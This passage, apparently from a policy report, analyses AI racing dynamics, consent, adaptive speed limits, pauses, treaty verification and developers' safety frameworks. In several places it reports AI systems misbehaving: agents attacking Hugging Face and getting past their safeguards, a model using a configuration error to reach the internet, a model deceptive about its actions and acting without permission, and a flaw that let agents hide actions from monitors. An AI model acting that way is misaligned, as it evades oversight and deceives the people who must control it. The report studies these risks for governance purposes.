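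With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If *g*, the rate of safety research, rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because the firms gain less by moving faster than safety research. But a hazard too low to stop a race can still be terrible for everyone else. With a hazard of 0.4 and *g* at 0.5, the firms race, and the chance of disaster within five periods is 1 − e^(−0.4 × 5), or 86%.

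Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. In the same example, with a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, the firms can sustain restraint only if they learn of each other's progress within about 0.6 periods. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that information increases the danger, but in its model the teams choose their safety level only once, while in Fudenberg and Koh's each firm can reward its rival's restraint with its own. Real companies can adjust their plans too, although information about a close rival could still tempt them to cut corners.

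In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can stop developing a technology but never restart. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so it ends when both firms have stopped. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises exponentially. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3, after running a 22% risk of disaster. If their market shares depend on who is ahead, they may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8, after running a 78% risk.

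Those figures assume that each firm knows immediately when the other stops. Both may race until disaster strikes if they find out too slowly, or if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. Finding out faster can even do harm when trust is moderate, because each firm can more easily wait for the other to stop first.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much a common rule could reduce the chance of catastrophe. If going at full speed carries a 75% chance, the chance is 69 percentage points lower under the rule than in a race. If full speed carries a 25% chance, it is 21 points lower. Coordination looks very valuable in both cases, but the 75% and 25% figures are forecasters' judgements, and both are well above the medians in surveys of AI researchers.

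### If we don't, someone else will

The leaders of a careful laboratory might accept all this and still conclude that they should launch first, because a less careful rival otherwise will. Suppose their system carries a 10% risk of ruin and the rival's carries 20%. If launching first prevents the rival's launch, it halves the risk. If the rival launches anyway, the total risk rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Launching first therefore lowers the risk only if it has more than a 44% chance of preventing the rival's launch.

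The rival must also be likely to launch if the careful laboratory holds back. If the chance of that is only 50%, holding back carries a 10% risk, so going first can't reduce the risk even if it is certain to stop the rival. The careful laboratory must also not make its rival more reckless. If competition raises the risk of the rival's system from 20% to 30%, going first must have at least a 63% chance of preventing the rival's launch.

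The leaders must also be right that they are the careful ones. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that distrust of DeepMind helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, and that distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. The founders may still have been right, since a newcomer could improve safety throughout the industry, but each new company also gave the others another rival to worry about. Häggström accepts that "someone else will" explains the companies' behaviour, but he doesn't think it excuses it.

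People make the same argument about the United States and China, often by calling the race a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by building AI whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies that this is true only if the risk of disaster is low. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss from disaster, and 0 the value of a world where neither side builds. If the other side pauses, building is worse than pausing when

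*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

This limit is the break-even risk again, calculated from one side's winnings instead of the world's. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10%. When the risk is above the limit, the race is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if it is sure the other will. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the limit, because neither side loses if both pause.

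A treaty between such countries would need reliable assurance more than threats. The two governments would also have to roughly agree on how large the risk is. If the limit is 10%, a government that estimates the risk at 2% will build, and one that estimates it at 20% will then build too. A commenter on the post adds that leaders who expect AI to save them from ageing may value winning far more than the example assumes, which would raise the limit.

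*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that the prize may be smaller than people say, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. It adds that a country's fear of domination by a rival is as good a reason to seek an agreement as to race. This is persuasive if an agreement is possible, but a government that thinks its rival would cheat still faces the calculation above.

### Consent to a shared risk

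A surgeon needs the patient's permission even when an operation is clearly a good bet. Consent works in medicine because one patient can refuse an operation without preventing another from having it. It can't work the same way for superintelligence, because once someone launches one, nobody can opt out of living in that world.

Häggström reports that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent doesn't suit decisions of this kind. If everyone has a veto, hardly any large project can go ahead. Even if only one person in a million objected to a launch, there would be 8,000 vetoes. Anything weaker than a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", so Hansson would not call it informed consent.

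Häggström agrees, but thinks companies still need democratic consent from the whole population, partly because even a successful launch would transform work and society. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he saw neither condition met in 2025. Polls can't replace such elections. In a Pew survey from February 2026, cited in the post on the prisoner's dilemma, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. Those answers suggest public unease, but a government couldn't determine from them whether to allow a particular launch.

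Collective authorisation could mean that a parliament sets the largest acceptable risk and a regulator applies that limit to each system. Citizens would then consent to a procedure rather than to every launch. People who lose an ordinary vote can accept the result partly because they may win the next one. An irreversible launch may remove that chance, which is a reason to require more than a simple majority.

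A national vote also leaves out most of the people at risk. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would not authorise a risk to the other 96%. An international body could represent more of them, but if every government had a veto, the most pessimistic one could block a risk that all the others accepted.

Supporters of an early launch can reply that refusal is imposed on people too. Nobody asks patients with fatal diseases whether they consent to a delay, and the old and the sick have the most to lose from it. Suppose 1% of people will die within a year unless a system is launched now, and the system would give each of them another 20 years. A year's delay then loses an average of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 years of life per person. If everyone else has 40 years left on average, the delay has to reduce the risk of ruin by about half a percentage point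 to save as many years as it loses.

A majority could vote for the wrong choice. If the delay reduced the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would take about five times as many years of life as it saved, but the healthy 99% would gain from it and could outvote the sick.

This reply is a strong objection to treating refusal as a neutral default, but it doesn't give the sick, or a company acting on their behalf, the right to decide for everyone. A dying patient who takes an experimental drug risks only their own life, while a launch would also risk the lives of people who had refused.

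## Decision rules that keep the option to stop

Some people who would refuse a launch might accept a smaller step if they trusted that someone could still stop the next one. Developers and regulators can divide a large commitment into steps, but they need a rule that specifies what to measure, which result means stopping, and who checks it. The decision to stop has to come before the irreversible step, such as releasing model weights, because a failed test is of little use after others have downloaded them.

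### A limit that rises as people learn

*Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, combines two kinds of learning that were studied separately by Acemoglu and Lensman and by Gans. In its model, a firm learns about a technology's dangers both by expanding it and as time passes, but can never shrink it. A regulator sees some of the same evidence and sets a maximum scale for each period, and the firm can stay below that maximum without penalty.

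To set this adaptive speed limit, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if it ran the firm itself and had only its own evidence. It takes into account that it can expand later after good news but can't undo an expansion after bad news. Reassuring evidence therefore tends to raise the limit, and alarming evidence can stop it from rising.

Suppose expanding a technology is worth 1 to society if it is safe and −2 if it is harmful. The firm would gain 1 or lose only 1, because other people bear half of the loss. Leaving aside the value of waiting, society should expand if the chance of harm is below 33%, but the firm will want to expand if it is below 50%. The regulator estimates the chance at 30% from its own evidence, so it permits the expansion. If the firm's private tests raise the estimate to 60%, the firm holds back and spares society an expected loss of 0.8. If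 they raise it only to 40%, the firm goes ahead, at an expected loss to society of 0.2. But a regulator who never saw those tests would have gone ahead in both cases, so society is no worse off for leaving the choice to the firm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this holds however the firm learns, as long as the firm is at least as willing to gamble as society. No tax or other rule has a better worst case. In other cases, though, the rule can block worthwhile expansion. If the regulator estimates a 40% chance of harm from its evidence, the rule allows no expansion, even if the firm's private tests have lowered the estimate to 10% and expanding would be worth 0.7.

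Governments often announce strict rules and later find reasons to relax them. A second theorem shows that, among the rules with the best worst-case outcome, only the speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to switch. If the rule instead rewarded a firm for approaching the limit, the regulator would later do better by dropping the reward, because a firm with bad news would then be more willing to stop.

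Both theorems assume that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator and that the regulator can enforce the limit. The first assumption is usually reasonable, but in July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to monitor it. For AI, a regulator might measure scale by the computing power used in training or by the number of users. Either measure could miss a small model that improves quickly on the company's own machines.

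### A cap on danger and a cap on delay

A regulator could cap the risk of AI development instead of its scale. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. One example it gives is a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. But a regulator who delays the leading companies too long may let a foreign rival overtake them.

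*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, examines when a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to have every advance arrive no more than a year later than it would at full speed. The scenario starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. At full speed, getting from the first to the second takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk that people permanently lose control. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

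The ceiling is a hazard of 0.049 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety research, just operating the final model would carry a hazard 57 times as high, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. Even with all of the developer's computing power, each halving would take them 2.9 months, for a total of at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could fulfill both promises.

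That minimum leaves no computing power for developing the final model, so a workable policy needs more productive research. Gan proposes that the developer first spend a year using all its computing power for safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original 18-month programme with 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, while the rest stays on safety research. Under this policy, the developer keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed figure.

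At that lower limit, the learn-first policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. This comparison understates the benefit because the 75% figure assumes more productive safety research. With equally productive research, the learn-first policy leaves a 2% risk. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, and the loss comes early because they receive nothing for the first 30 months. In the model, computing power still doubles every six months throughout, though it is hard to see who would pay for the chips.

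The 75% risk, the 18 months and the year's lead are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not estimates from data. Gan derived the productivity of safety research from another of the group's judgments, that a cap enforced by outside assessors would reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%. A reader who thinks the full-speed risk is 10% can lower the hazard and the ceiling in proportion without changing the required productivity. But both promises depend on how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, and nobody has measured that.

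The learn-first policy also relies on early research continuing to protect later models. If half of what that research teaches becomes useless as capability rises, the policy needs safety research to be more productive than assumed in the scenario. A ceiling on monthly hazard also only weakly limits total risk. A hazard that stayed at 0.049 for all 30 months would add up to a 77% risk.

A regulator could instead fix the share of computing power that goes to safety research. Inspectors would have to check how companies use their chips, which is easier than measuring a hazard, although they might struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. A fixed share makes the dates predictable but leaves the risk uncertain, the opposite of a ceiling on risk. In one version, keeping to the ceiling delays progress by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52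 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government whose rival could catch up in a year would probably abandon the ceiling before either delay ended.

Developers could also take the extra computing power for safety only from what they use to serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that this could reduce the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any advance. Rivals would therefore get no chance to gain ground, but the approach also creates no occasion for anyone to stop.

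### When a pause teaches nothing

A pause is useful mainly because researchers can learn during it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, which gives a risk of 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% risk corresponds to an *H* of 1.386. Let *m* be roughly the share of later hazard that a month of research removes, *A* the hazard still ahead, and *w* the monthly hazard of keeping the current model running. Each month of a short pause then saves about

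*mA* − *w*

At the start of the scenario, this is (0.086 × 1.386) − 0.002, or 0.117. It turns negative after about 16 months because by then the current model is dangerous to keep running and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

Bostrom expected the most useful pause to come once the final system existed. In this scenario, a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability to safety research works best at the beginning, when it lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. Among the cases Gan tested, waiting until the ninth month is best only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early becomes obsolete. Even then, waiting lowers the remaining risk only from 30% to 27%.

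Slowing down increases the risk if researchers learn nothing, because the developer takes the same dangerous steps but runs each dangerous model for longer. A rule that cut capability research from 50% to 7.7% of computing power would extend the 18 months to 30 and raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

An early, complete halt can lower the risk even without any learning. The first model is fairly safe to keep running, and computing power grows during the halt, so the developer later passes through the dangerous levels faster. A 12-month halt at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while it lasts and removes 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the risk by nearly five percentage points. A halt that begins after about month 13 raises the risk.

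This argument for an early pause is fragile because it assumes that advancing twice as fast is only twice as dangerous per month, so that hurrying through a level doesn't raise the total danger of getting through it. If haste itself causes accidents, the rush after the pause could add more danger than the pause prevented.

### A pause between rivals

A country that adopts a ceiling alone may make the world less safe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival that is six months behind the leader and learns about safety half as fast. If both race, the global risk is 80%. If the leader follows one version of the ceiling, its own system becomes safer, but the global risk rises to 97% because the leader slows down late, which lets the rival catch up when the systems are most dangerous.

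Both countries could pause instead, as the United States and China do from 2035 to 2040 in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Each would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips, audit data centres and confine training runs to audited sites. An inspector's report is useful only if the other country still has time to respond. In Gan's example, the follower would at first need 12 months to overtake a paused leader in secret. It makes most of its progress by copying the leader, and copying gets slower as the gap closes.

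The later in the pause a secret programme starts, the less time it would take, even if neither country advances, because both keep adding chips. Inspectors therefore have to get better at detecting one as the pause goes on.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to overtake | Detections per month needed to deter cheating | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
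| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The last column depends on how the two governments value each outcome. In the example, each values a continued pause at 2.5, an open race at 1 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the race resumes. If the probability of that is *q*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q*, which is no better than the pause once *q* reaches 32%. The pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than an open race, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. That much spending provides a detection rate of 0.056 a month, at which inspectors need 6.9 months to have a 32% chance of catching a cheat. From about month 19, the follower could overtake the leader in less time than that, so the agreement fails.

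If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until about month 32. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. If the leader needed two months to restart its own programme, the agreement could last only 11 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could overtake it in only 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost. If inspectors could verify it, the two countries could also agree to add no more chips, which would keep the response time from shrinking.

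Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Even an agreement that deters cheating in this sense would let a secret advance succeed 68% of the time, which a cautious government would be unlikely to accept. The benefit of a pause is also uncertain. A two-year pause lowers the global risk to 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's system, but the risk is 79% if the other country carries on regardless.

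Governments can prepare to verify a pause before deciding whether they want one. IFP, an American policy institute, recommended in August 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China for this preparation, and described the aim as creating option value. Preparing should require little of governments compared with pausing, and without it, those that later want to stop together may have no way to check each other's compliance.

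### Capability thresholds

Developers' rules are mostly based on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. Being able to stop during development makes sense for a system that might do irreversible damage before it is deployed. But developers have to recognise in time that a model has reached the threshold, which is hard if a capability appears abruptly in training.

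The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, but management makes the final decision. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the adjustment didn't increase the overall risk. A company that wants to launch has an incentive to conclude that the risk wouldn't increase.

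OpenAI's 2025 framework sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria, one of which is that they can be measured. Other risks go on a research list and don't trigger a stop. In April 2025 that list included models undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming. The agents that attacked Hugging Face the next year got past the safeguards around them, so OpenAI had identified a real danger but set no rule for stopping it. OpenAI (2026) later explained how its practices fit Californian and European law, but kept the framework as their foundation.

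*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes Anthropic's policy that year of sending high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's pause commitment now depends partly on its rivals' progress, not only on evidence of danger. It is weakest when the race is closest, which is also when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

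### The stops of 2026

In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired them and resumed training on 1 October, without internet access. It disclosed this three weeks later.

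In late September OpenAI had also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was not part of the training pause. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. A threshold based on what a model can do might miss these faults in how it behaves.

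Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. It said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch.

| Decision | What prompted it | Had the harm already begun? | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training | A model reached the internet | Yes, to a limited extent | Little, since the company disclosed the restart three weeks late |
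| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results in safety tests | No, customers never received it | The company's account of its own tests |
| Anthropic delays training | Not an incident, according to the company | No, that training had not begun | The company's statement |

The cancelled release is the best evidence that a safety test can change a company's decision before customers have a model. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by cancelling it. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hopes to retrain the same underlying model for later versions. We can't infer from this that a company would give up a release its lead depended on. OpenAI probably gave up more by pausing training, since the pause affected its most capable models and, OpenAI said, hurt it competitively, but it paused only after the containment had failed.

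Outsiders learned more when OpenAI let them inspect its systems. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when they reported in October. Inspections like this can find faults a company has missed, but reviewers need to return to confirm that the faults have been fixed.

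### Safety cases before training

A safety case, unlike a threshold, puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where accidents can kill people have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers make such a case for developing a system as well as for deploying it.

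On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making its training safer, which cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI recommended storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and monitoring that alerts staff and automatically pauses a run. It also recommended that developers track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of recognition that block further progress. These measures address what went wrong in July more directly than a capability threshold does. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

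By November OpenAI had gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models attack the barriers. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but both groups belong to the organisation that wants to release the model.

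A convincing safety case can still be flawed, as some of the collider arguments were. People who don't depend on the launch have more reason to look hard for the flaws.

### Limits that outsiders could enforce

In early December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people understand. Their proposal is similar in form to an adaptive speed limit. InfoCom reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a limit, and that society could raise the limits as safety methods improved.

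OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower score means better prediction. It changes fairly smoothly as models improve, so developers could anticipate reaching a limit. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from letting a model reason step by step. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its score. Nobody else can verify the published scores, because they come from OpenAI's internal code, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, which could do some of this work, but it would be checking the companies that founded it.

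A public agency would be more independent, but it might not have the power to stop anything. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require developers to submit models to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute concludes that the requirement would be effective only if the agency had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. If a missed deadline blocked the release instead, developers would have a reason to want the agency well funded. But an understaffed agency could then delay a system that could save lives, so the law would need to include an appeals process.
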